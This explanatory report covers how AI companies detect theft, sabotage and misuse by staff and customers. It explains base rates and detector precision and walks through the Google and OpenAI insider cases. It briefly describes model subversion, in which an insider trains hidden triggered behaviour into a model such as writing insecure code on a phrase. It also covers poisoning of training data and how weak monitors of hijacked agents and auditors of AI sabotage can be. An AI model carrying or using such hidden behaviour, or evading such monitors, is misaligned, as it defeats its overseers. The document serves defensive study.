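# Detecting misuse and sabotage intent among AI company staff and customers

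## What counts as misuse or sabotage intent, and who is being watched?

Companies that develop AI models watch their staff for signs of theft or sabotage, and their customers for signs that somebody is using a model to prepare an attack, a fraud or a weapon. Most of the evidence comes from routine business records, such as logs of file transfers, payment details and the questions people send to a model. Reviewers have to judge intent from these records. Monitoring staff is part of insider threat management, an older field that is well established in banking and government. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have studied insider threats since 2001 and have collected more than 3,000 incidents. Monitoring customers is newer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors about risks from both hostile insiders and harmful users in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),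 which registered its shares for public sale.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has accepted a job with a competitor. In her last two weeks, she copies four hundred files from a shared drive to a laptop. She may be preparing handover notes for her successor or taking her employer's training methods with her. Either way, the log shows the same name, file names, time and destination.

Suppose also that a customer sends forty separate chemistry questions over three weeks, covering solvents, reaction temperatures, filtration and the disposal of by-products. The company knows the customer only by an email address and a payment card. The questions might come from someone writing exercises for a university course, or from someone who has split a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless one at a time.

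### The basic terms

An insider is a person with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or information, such as an employee, a contractor or an intern. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a broader definition that covers anyone who has or once had such access, including a repair person with a badge. An API customer is a person or organisation whose software sends requests to a company's model through an application programming interface (API). Misuse means using a model, or one's authorised access, for a harmful or forbidden purpose.

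Sabotage is deliberate damage to a company's models, data, code or operations. AI companies face some forms of it that banks and power stations do not. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish model sabotage, in which an attacker makes a model less capable, from model subversion, in which an attacker trains hidden behaviour into a model so that it serves the attacker. A subverted coding model might write insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Loss of capability is fairly easy to spot because test scores fall, but hidden behaviour may not appear during testing. When testing reveals little, evidence about the people who had access to the model matters more. Much of the data used in later stages of training is private, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning it generally requires insider access.

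A weak signal is an observation that is somewhat more common among people who intend harm than among others, but not by enough to identify them. The engineer's file transfer and the customer's run of questions are both weak signals. A flag is a mark, made by a person or an automated system, that someone's activity needs review. It is not a finding that the person did anything wrong.

### Act, breach and intent

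A harmful act is an event with a bad effect, such as a copy of a model leaving the company, someone wiping a training run, or malware that a model helped to write infecting a hospital's computers. A breach is an act that breaks a rule in an employment contract, a security policy or a provider's terms of use. Intent is the purpose for which someone acted. Nobody can observe it directly, so an investigator has to infer it from what the person did, said and concealed.

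Harm, a broken rule and harmful intent can each occur without the others. CISA's list of accidents includes an employee mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. This harms the company and may break its rules on handling documents, but the employee did not intend it. An engineer who copies her own slides to a personal memory stick because the office network is slow has broken a rule but harmed nobody. A customer who plans to make a poison and has so far asked only about what any textbook explains has harmful intent but has not yet done anything harmful, and someone reading any single question could not point to a breach.

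The usual definitions of insider threat include both intentional and unintentional harm. CISA's covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon, defines the threat to include people who act "either maliciously or unintentionally". This makes sense for a security department, which wants to prevent leaks whatever the reason for them. It is less useful to whoever must decide whether to dismiss an engineer or call the police, since both decisions depend heavily on intent.

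Breaches of computer rules are much easier to record than intentions, but even a proven breach can be weak evidence of what the person intended. People with no ill purpose break these rules too, often because the rules get in the way of their work. Gardner and colleagues recommend that companies include violations of their computer-use policies in the analysis of insider risk, partly because such violations may reveal "rule breakers who might be more likely to commit malicious actions", but they do not estimate how much more likely.

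Some people could also do serious harm without an obvious breach. Banerjee and Aarne point to senior executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of their own conduct. US law is also unsettled here. They say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested that law against an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

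### Whose intent?

Knowing that an account did something harmful does not tell an investigator who was behind it or why. Malicious users act for gain, out of conviction or from a grievance. CISA mentions people who want to "get even" after a missed promotion or a dismissal, and Banerjee and Aarne add recruits of foreign intelligence services and people with ideological motives. Careless users have no such purpose, and CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, from accident.

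Coercion fits badly into this scheme. A coerced employee copies the files on purpose, but under threat and for someone else's purpose. In the file logs, this may look identical to malicious copying. CISA's page has a category for insiders who collude with outsiders but none for insiders whom outsiders coerce. Anthropic warned in its share filing that outsiders could pressure its employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Aviv Nahum, the head of the security vendor Above Security, similarly describes insiders who may be "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware that they are helping an attacker". A vendor gains from a broad definition of the problem, but Anthropic's filing supports him on this point.

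When someone impersonates an account holder, the real account holder has no part in the misuse. In one case that Gardner and colleagues describe, a help-desk technician at a telecommunications firm stole colleagues' login details and passed them to an outsider, who used them to break into the company's website. Anyone reading the logs would at first have suspected the colleagues. Customers can be impersonated too. A provider recognises a customer's software by its API key, a string of characters, and anyone who steals the key can send requests in the customer's name and at the customer's expense. If the provider closes the account to stop the thief, the victim loses access as well.

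An employee can also be using a false identity from the first day of a job. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote technology jobs in the United States. Some ran "laptop farms", collections of employers' computers kept at an American address so that workers abroad appeared to be in the country. Such a worker has a valid login and a manager who expects the work, so the usual search for outsiders using stolen accounts would not detect them.

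### Staff and customers compared

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). No comparable number exists for the people behind its API accounts, because one person can open several accounts and a single account can serve thousands of users of someone else's product. How thoroughly Anthropic verifies its customers also depends on the channel they use to reach its models, according to NDTV Profit's report on the company's S-1 filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

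| | Staff and other insiders | API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Thousands at a large developer, and the company can count them | Uncertain, since accounts do not correspond to persons |
| What the company knows about them | Name, work history, performance, often a background check | From a verified organisation down to an email address and a means of payment |
| Access they hold | By role: code, training data, unreleased models, sometimes model weights | The model's answers, within the provider's limits |
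| Records they leave | Logins, file transfers, messages, building entry, travel, personnel files | Requests and answers where the provider keeps them, volume and timing, network addresses, payments |
| Harm they could do | Theft of weights or methods, poisoned data, hidden behaviours, deleted work | Help with cyberattacks, fraud or weapons; bulk collection of answers to train a competing model (illicit distillation) |
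| Legal relation to the company | Employment or service contract, duties of confidence, labour and privacy law | Terms of use; the customer's own users may have no contract with the provider |

Much of the difference between the harm that staff and customers could do comes from model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, potentially without any of the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the weights worth stealing, but it found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Companies therefore guard against this harm without a public record of how an insider would go about it. A customer can usually do less harm per account, but needs only the access that the company sells. Anthropic's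 IPO filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, gave cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples of what "those who wish to do harm" might attempt.

The two columns overlap in places because employees use models too, often before anyone outside can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers the possibility that people within AI companies could use advanced internal models for bioweapons development or large-scale cyberattacks, harms one would otherwise associate with customers. A company knows more about its staff than its customers, but that knowledge has limits. *AI Security Priorities* judges the commercial background checks used by most technology companies to be insufficient against state-backed infiltrators. It argues for government clearances or something like them, which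 would mean collecting much more information about every applicant.

### Why no single record shows intent

A log entry contains an event, a time and an account name, but no reason, and most of the actions involved in theft or sabotage also have everyday uses. In the incidents that Gardner and colleagues analysed, email was the most common way of taking data out, with 141 cases compared with 90 for removable media. Resignation came up as a source of stress in 245 incidents, and a move to a competitor as a concerning behaviour in 89. All of these fit the engineer with the four hundred files. But the collection includes only people whom a court convicted or found liable, so the counts leave out the many employees who resign, join a competitor and take nothing.

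The evidence that would clear her or count against her is spread across several departments. The IT department has the file log, and the personnel department has the date of her resignation. Perhaps only her manager knows where she is going, and the message asking her to prepare a handover may be in a mailbox that no investigator has opened. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the personnel department report every resignation to the insider-risk team. Analysts would then review the person's activity from at least 90 days before the resignation until departure, because malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving. Gardner and colleagues list 40 kinds of record that analysts could use, of which 25 are technical, such as login, printer and network logs, and 15 are not, such as travel reports, company credit-card records and performance evaluations.

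Combining records can reveal suspicious activity that no single record shows. If an office workstation shows a local login but the building's entry system has no trace of the employee that day, someone else may be using the account. In another case, an insider switched off antivirus software, installed malware, used it to enter her supervisor's system and planted code on a critical server to cause damage later. Her employer treated the security events as isolated and did not respond to any of them. This example may make detection look somewhat easier than it was, because whoever reconstructed the sequence already knew the outcome, while an analyst at the time would have seen these events among many other small anomalies.

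CISA gives similar advice in its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, which it revised on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency recommends a standing group from physical security, personnel, IT, legal and privacy teams that can pool what they know. The new material on AI covers insiders with privileged access who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. An investigator would need to understand the training work well enough to tell a malicious change from an ordinary experiment that went badly, and few personnel or legal departments can do that on their own.

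Signals about customers are even more scattered, and some lie outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators learn of concerning activity from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. They work out who is behind an account only "where the evidence allows", which suggests that the company bans some accounts without learning whose they are. For the customer with the chemistry questions, the product logs hold the text, and the payment records hold a card and perhaps a country. A security firm may know that the same network address appeared in an earlier fraud. If the questions came through another company's study app, that company may be the only one that knows whether all forty came from one student or each came from a different student.

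Companies may store records separately for financial or legal reasons. Gardner and colleagues note that software that combines logs can cost more than a company will pay. European data-protection law also restricts employers from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for, so an employer can't automatically use a travel reimbursement claim in a security investigation. Even when a company lawfully combines its records, the result is only a probability that an engineer or customer means harm, and that probability depends heavily on how rare such people are among everyone the company watches.

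## Why do weak signals flag so many innocent people?

Most of the people a company flags are innocent because very few of the people it watches intend harm. Even a detector that seldom errs will flag many innocent people if it checks thousands of them for each person who intends harm. The base rate is the share of the monitored group that intends harm. The detection rate is the share of people intending harm whom the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. These three rates determine the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged people who intend harm.

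Anyone deciding what to do about a flag needs to know the precision, but people often greatly overestimate it because they neglect the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates the mistake with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, because the healthy women who wrongly test positive far outnumber the women with cancer.

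### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If one employee in a thousand intends harm, the odds for an employee picked at random are 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of harm after a signal = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

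The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a signal is when a person intends harm than when they do not. For a detector's flag, it equals the detection rate divided by the false positive rate.

Suppose 5 of the 5,000 staff at a hypothetical company intend harm. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate would flag 4 of the 5 and about 100 of the other 4,995. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 40 (80% divided by 2%), so it raises the odds that an employee intends harm from 1:999 to about 1:25. That is strong evidence, but a flagged employee still has about a 96% chance of being innocent.

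A better detection rate would hardly help this company. If the detector caught all five harmful employees, its precision would rise from about 4% to 5%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 7%. The base rate matters even more, and no company knows its own. With 50 harmful employees instead of 5, the same detector would have a precision of 29%, and with only one it would fall below 1%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects AI-written essays. The same detector's positive results are right about 16% of the time in one population of essays and 95% in another.

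A provider has far more customers than staff, so it needs a much lower false positive rate when screening customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts are harmful. Suppose also that its classifier, a program that sorts requests into permitted and suspected harmful, detects 90% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It would flag 90 harmful accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct, even though its likelihood ratio of 900 is far better than the staff detector's.

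Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on about 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and only some 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring all the alarms, including the real ones. He based this on evidence from control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run comparable experiments on intrusion detection. He also assumed the number of intrusions rather than measuring it, but even with ten times as many, more than 80%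 of alarms would be false at the 1 in 1,000 rate.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real software. Some programs that looked for known methods of attack came close to meeting it. Programs that flagged whatever was unusual for a user had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Behaviour analytics, which compares a person's activity with their own past activity or with that of their peers, takes the second approach. Companies use it because a dishonest insider may not break any rule that a program could check for.

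Those tests are more than 25 years old, but newer detectors still raise many false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs meant to recognise when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well a program ranks attacks above harmless cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of the cases were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for each true one. It flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of "hard negatives", the harmless cases that were difficult to tell from attacks. The false positive rate for a whole population can therefore badly understate the risk to some of its members. A customer who tests software for security flaws, or an engineer whose job is to move large files, may be wrongly flagged much more often than average.

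### Combining checks and signals

A company can check flagged accounts again with a different method. Suppose the classifier flags customers based on their requests, and the company then examines how each flagged customer signed up and pays. Suppose also that this second check has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it flags 81 of the 90 harmful accounts and about 100 of the 10,000 innocent ones. Precision rises from under 1% to about 45%.

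Combining the classifier with the account check helps much less if the two share a weakness. Many of the innocent accounts might belong to security researchers, who ask about malware and sign up through anonymising networks for their own protection. If the account check flags 20% of the classifier's false positives instead of 1%, about 2,000 innocent accounts remain flagged along with the 81 harmful ones. A provider that tested the account check on a random sample of customers could still measure a false positive rate of 1% and miss this problem. To detect it, the provider would have to test the check on innocent accounts that the classifier had already flagged.

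| Invented example | Harmful people or accounts flagged | Innocent ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, one detector | 4 of 5 | About 100 | 4% |
| Customers, classifier only | 90 of 100 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Customers, classifier and independent account check | 81 of 100 | About 100 | 45% |
| Customers, classifier and account check with a shared weakness | 81 of 100 | About 2,000 | 4% |

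The same problem arises when an analyst combines several signals about one person. Suppose the engineer who is leaving for a competitor has copied hundreds of files, logged in late at night and spent time on the competitor's website. Taken alone, these signals have likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 4. If the signals were independent, the analyst could multiply the ratios to get 200. Starting odds of 1 to 999 would then become 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%.

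An innocent person who is preparing to change jobs may copy files for her handover, work late to finish her projects and read about her next employer. The late logins and the browsing are unsurprising once an analyst has seen the copied files, so they add little evidence. If the three signals have a combined likelihood ratio of only 12, the odds are 12 to 999 and the probability is about 1%. Multiplying their separate ratios would overstate that probability fourteenfold. A scoring system that adds points for each signal has the same flaw unless its designers have corrected for the overlap.

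When signals are dependent, a combination can also be stronger evidence than its parts, as with the office login on a day when the employee never entered the building. To judge how strong the evidence is, a company has to find out how often innocent people show the same combination. Carnegie Mellon's collection can't be used to measure this because it contains only proven cases.

Watching more kinds of record also produces more coincidences. If each of the 40 kinds in the Carnegie Mellon guide had a 2% chance of looking odd for an innocent employee in a given month, independently of the others, about 55% of innocent employees would have at least one oddity that month. Requiring three oddities before a flag would reduce this to about 5%, but the company would then miss an insider who left only two. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models this trade-off for surveillance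 systems that match people against lists of suspicious attributes. As the required number of matches rises, false positives fall very rapidly. Detections stay high until the requirement exceeds the number of matches expected from a real target, then fall too.

Repeating a check can add little information if it makes the same errors each time. In a 2003 letter to Congress, the Association for Computing Machinery warned that monthly screening of everyone in the United States could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year, even if the system were 99.9% accurate. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that this estimate treated each month's errors as largely independent, when a system would probably repeat many of them. At the invented company with 5,000 staff, a monthly check with a 2% false positive rate would flag more than 1,000 innocent employees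 within a year if the errors were independent. If the errors recurred perfectly, it would flag the same 100 people every month, and an analyst would learn nothing new from the later flags.

### Setting the threshold

Many detectors give each person or account a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be for a flag. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more guilty ones. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this tradeoff with polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Some US agencies use them to screen employees for spies. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, the same base rate as in the staff example. With the threshold set to catch 80% of spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the test. With a much higher threshold,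 only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

Failing the test at the sensitive setting multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5, and failing it at the strict setting multiplies them by about 50. Even at the strict setting, about 95% of those who fail are loyal. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees, even though it had assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. It accepted that polygraphs might deter spying and prompt confessions, but these benefits come from people's belief in the test. An employer could get similar benefits from monitoring that detects little, as long as staff think it works.

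Jensen and colleagues explain that the best threshold depends on how rare the targets are and how harmful each kind of error is, and reasonable people disagree about how harmful the errors are. The harm from a false positive also depends on what the company does next. As a rule of thumb, an action is worth taking when the odds that the person is guilty exceed the harm the action would do if the person were innocent, divided by the harm it would prevent if the person were guilty.

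Suppose a theft would cost the invented company $1 million. An analyst's discreet review of an employee's file logs costs $500 and would uncover one planned theft in ten, so reviewing a guilty employee prevents an average loss of $100,000. The review is worthwhile if the odds of guilt are above 1 to 200, and a flagged employee's odds are about 1 to 25. Dismissing a guilty employee would prevent the whole loss. If dismissing an innocent one costs $500,000, including her lost income and the company's expenses, dismissal is worthwhile only if the odds of guilt are above 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The engineer's odds would be lower than this even if her three signals were independent.

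A threshold of 33% is also too low in practice, because it compares dismissal with doing nothing. The company could ask the engineer's manager about the files or limit her access until she leaves, which might prevent most of the loss at a small fraction of the cost. It should therefore dismiss her only if dismissal would prevent enough additional harm to justify the additional cost. The threshold is also open to objection on grounds of fairness, because an employer that dismissed people at a probability of 33% would expect to be wrong about two out of three. Few employees would accept that error rate, even if the calculation supported it.

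Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Waiting does little harm when a signal concerns a slow pattern of odd logins, but if someone is copying model weights, the company may lose them while it waits.

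### Can a detector that is usually wrong still be useful?

After the September 11 attacks, US agencies considered searching large collections of personal data for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that this would fail for two reasons. First, attacks were too few and too different from one another for a program to learn a reliable pattern, whereas banks had thousands of known frauds a year to learn from. Second, a system with 99% accuracy would flag about 3 million of 300 million Americans as potential terrorists. They compared this with direct marketing, where more than 90% of the people on a mailing list typically buy nothing. A wasted letter costs the sender about a dollar, but a wasted investigation takes an investigator's time and intrudes on an innocent person.

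Their argument about patterns applies unevenly to AI companies. A provider that has confirmed many cases of fraud can train a classifier on them. But as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft for companies to learn from. A company can test its detectors on mock thefts, but without real ones it can't check a detection rate such as the 80% in the staff example.

Jonas and Harper also describe a list made shortly after the attacks by Hank Asher, the owner of a data company. He searched for people in America with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, and narrowed the results to 1,200 names. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, even with hindsight. But the hijackers' share of the list was more than 60,000 times their share of the US population, and investigators can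 look into 1,200 people. A better reason to doubt the method is that Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. His criteria also included ethnicity and religion, so his mistakes fell largely on innocent Muslims.

In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) gave the US Senate a general defence of such lists. He argued that any appreciable "lift" (a higher share of real targets among the people selected than in the population at large) helps an agency decide where to send its few analysts. Low precision is tolerable if a flag leads only to another look, and later stages can remove most of the false positives. He insisted that flags should never serve as proof of guilt or automatically lead to serious consequences. The National Research Council had similarly said that agencies should use polygraphs, if at all, only to trigger a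 detailed investigation.

Ted Senator (2009), in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, added that no serious designer would build a system with a single stage. In his example, 3,000 dangerous people live among 300 million, and investigators start with a high-risk group that makes up 5% of the population and whose members are ten times more likely to be dangerous. Two independent stages with accuracies of 99% and 99.9% would wrongly flag only about 150 innocent people in that group. But the group would include at most half of the dangerous people, so investigators would have to find the others by tracing their links to those already caught. Senator conceded that searching for patterns was unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population, which was much of what Jonas and Harper had claimed.

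Jensen and colleagues tested whether links between people improve detection, using a simulation of 5,000 people in groups of five, with about 2% of the groups harmful. A first pass gave each person an imperfect score, and a second pass averaged it with the scores of the people linked to them. Innocent people with high scores were mostly linked to innocent people with low ones, so their averages fell. The second pass did better than the first at every threshold. But the method would hardly help against someone acting alone. It could also make things worse if a whole group shared an innocent trait that misled the first pass, because the members' high scores would reinforce one another. For example, an engineering team might copy files and work nights before a product launch.

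Whether a detector with low precision is useful therefore depends largely on the review that follows. The classifier in the customer example narrows 10 million accounts to about 10,090 and raises the share of harmful ones from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each case could read them all in roughly a year. That effort seems worthwhile to find 90 accounts that might help with cyberattacks or weapons, if ten minutes is enough to tell them from the rest.

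In many cases, investigators will not have a more accurate follow-up test. The National Research Council noted that doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have either a far more accurate test than the polygraph or a more accurate follow-up test, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up. An investigator looking into the engineer may have a better check, since her manager can confirm that he asked for a handover. But rereading the forty chemistry questions will not show whether a teacher or a poisoner sent them. Human reviewers can also be poor at detecting sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates that, at an assumed base rate of 1%, only 1.6% of human auditors' flags would be correct.

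Review can also do harm. Harper (2007) told the Senate that false positives would expose law-abiding people to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior", and Taipale accepted that each further stage harms privacy in its own way. An analyst who checks whether an employee's file transfer matches her assigned project does her little harm. Reading her private messages or questioning her colleagues harms her more, even if she keeps her job, and the company would do this to about 25 innocent people for each guilty one.

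Being flagged can affect people even after the company has cleared them. Senator points out that once an organisation has judged someone low-risk, it can discard the information it collected, and perhaps have to repeat the analysis later, or keep the information and prevent its use for other purposes. If a company keeps the old flag on file, an analyst may count it as another signal the next time the same innocent habit sets off the detector.

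## What signals came before known insider cases at AI and technology companies?

Few accusations of theft or sabotage by AI company staff have reached a court. The two best-documented cases are those of Linwei Ding, whom a US jury convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is awaiting trial on a charge of secretly recording conversations at OpenAI. The best-known accusation of sabotage concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. An older case at Twitter involved the misuse of customers' data. Investigators later found many earlier signals in these cases, but the employers could not have seen some of them at the time, and others looked ordinary.

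### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential information about them. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024. The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

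| Date | Alleged event | Where a record probably existed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding copies more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account | Google's network logs |
| June 2022 | The head of a young Chinese company offers him the post of chief technology officer | His emails |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He stays in China and joins meetings with investors | Travel records |
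| By 30 May 2023 | He founds his own AI company and runs it | The new company's papers |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents the company at an investor conference in Beijing | The conference programme and audience |
| December 2023 | Another employee scans his badge at a Google building while he is in China | Door logs and cameras |

According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors later raised the number of files to more than 1,000. They also said Ding downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google.

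Google had the best chance of noticing the uploads, because they went out through its own network. It used data-loss-prevention software, which scans for confidential material leaving a company's systems. Ding allegedly got past it by first converting the material to another format, and he kept uploading for almost a year.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said Ding had an intern scan his badge several times. The scans made the door records false, so comparing them with computer logins would not have worked.

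Ding's outside roles would have been the most informative signal, but Google had little chance of learning about them. According to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about either company. His five months in China could have had an innocent explanation, because he had moved from there to the United States in 2010.

The indictment also describes how Google discovered the uploads. In early December 2023, Google detected that Ding had uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. When a company investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It suspended his access, searched his older network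 activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security staff then checked camera footage and found that someone else had used his badge.

Google therefore had a warning about three weeks before it understood what had happened. Ding gave its investigator an explanation that many innocent employees could also have given, and such explanations are usually true because so few of the thousands of staff are thieves. Searching his older logs on 8 December might have exposed him sooner, but Google did so only after the news from Beijing changed how it interpreted the uploads.

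### What the court decided about Ding's intent

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that his conduct would do so. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but overturned the espionage counts because there was insufficient evidence of that intent or knowledge, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

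Part of the difficulty is that two of the most suggestive facts date from after the period at issue. Chhabria's ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, roughly when he was copying the files. In November 2023, Ding's company circulated a document about adapting Google's platform to "China's national conditions", and late that year he applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. The judge held that a rational jury could not have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding had the same plans eighteen months earlier, though this is easy to assume in hindsight.

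Chhabria also described the theft very differently at different times. In his August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. When he sentenced Ding on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions can both be true, because in August he was considering whether Ding had knowingly worked for a government, and in September how severely to punish him for stealing from an employer.

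Ding was sentenced to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too lenient, while Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

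### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On or about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. These are allegations from the criminal complaint, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises.

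OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times. The company said it then used its internal AI models to identify the person responsible and trace the device. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), OpenAI also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

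A camera still from 5 October shows a man whom investigators identify as Alfozan looking behind the television, according to the caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. If the identification is right, he returned to the spot five days after OpenAI had found the recorder. Some news reports say the footage from that day shows him planting the recorder, but that does not fit the dates in the complaint. FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

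### The signals investigators found afterwards

Prosecutors later alleged a much longer history, and CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a court memorandum that contains much of it. They said that throughout 2025 and 2026, Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock had vested and he fully owned it. According to Cybernews, the filing did not state whether the royal had asked him to record anything or steal information.

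In August and September 2026, prosecutors say, he was also in touch with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. He allegedly asked Codex, an OpenAI AI tool used by the company's staff, for details of OpenAI's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, then for internal messages about it.

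Prosecutors say Alfozan installed the recorder on 28 September. In the days before, he allegedly used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build such a device and protect its contents. He had also booked a one-way flight to Riyadh with his wife and infant son for 12 October, and was due to start two months of parental leave that month. After his arrest, investigators found photographs on his phone of at least one other hidden recorder, and notes suggesting he planned to collect the devices before leaving.

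Before it found the recorder, OpenAI could have seen only a small part of this. It had the Codex queries on its own systems, but not the WhatsApp messages or the flight booking. Prosecutors did not name the chatbot, according to The Jerusalem Post. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI also had the questions, but to use them it would have had to trace a customer's account, through a marriage, to an employee who was not under suspicion. Hobbyists also ask how to build small recorders, so the questions alone would not have identified a spy.

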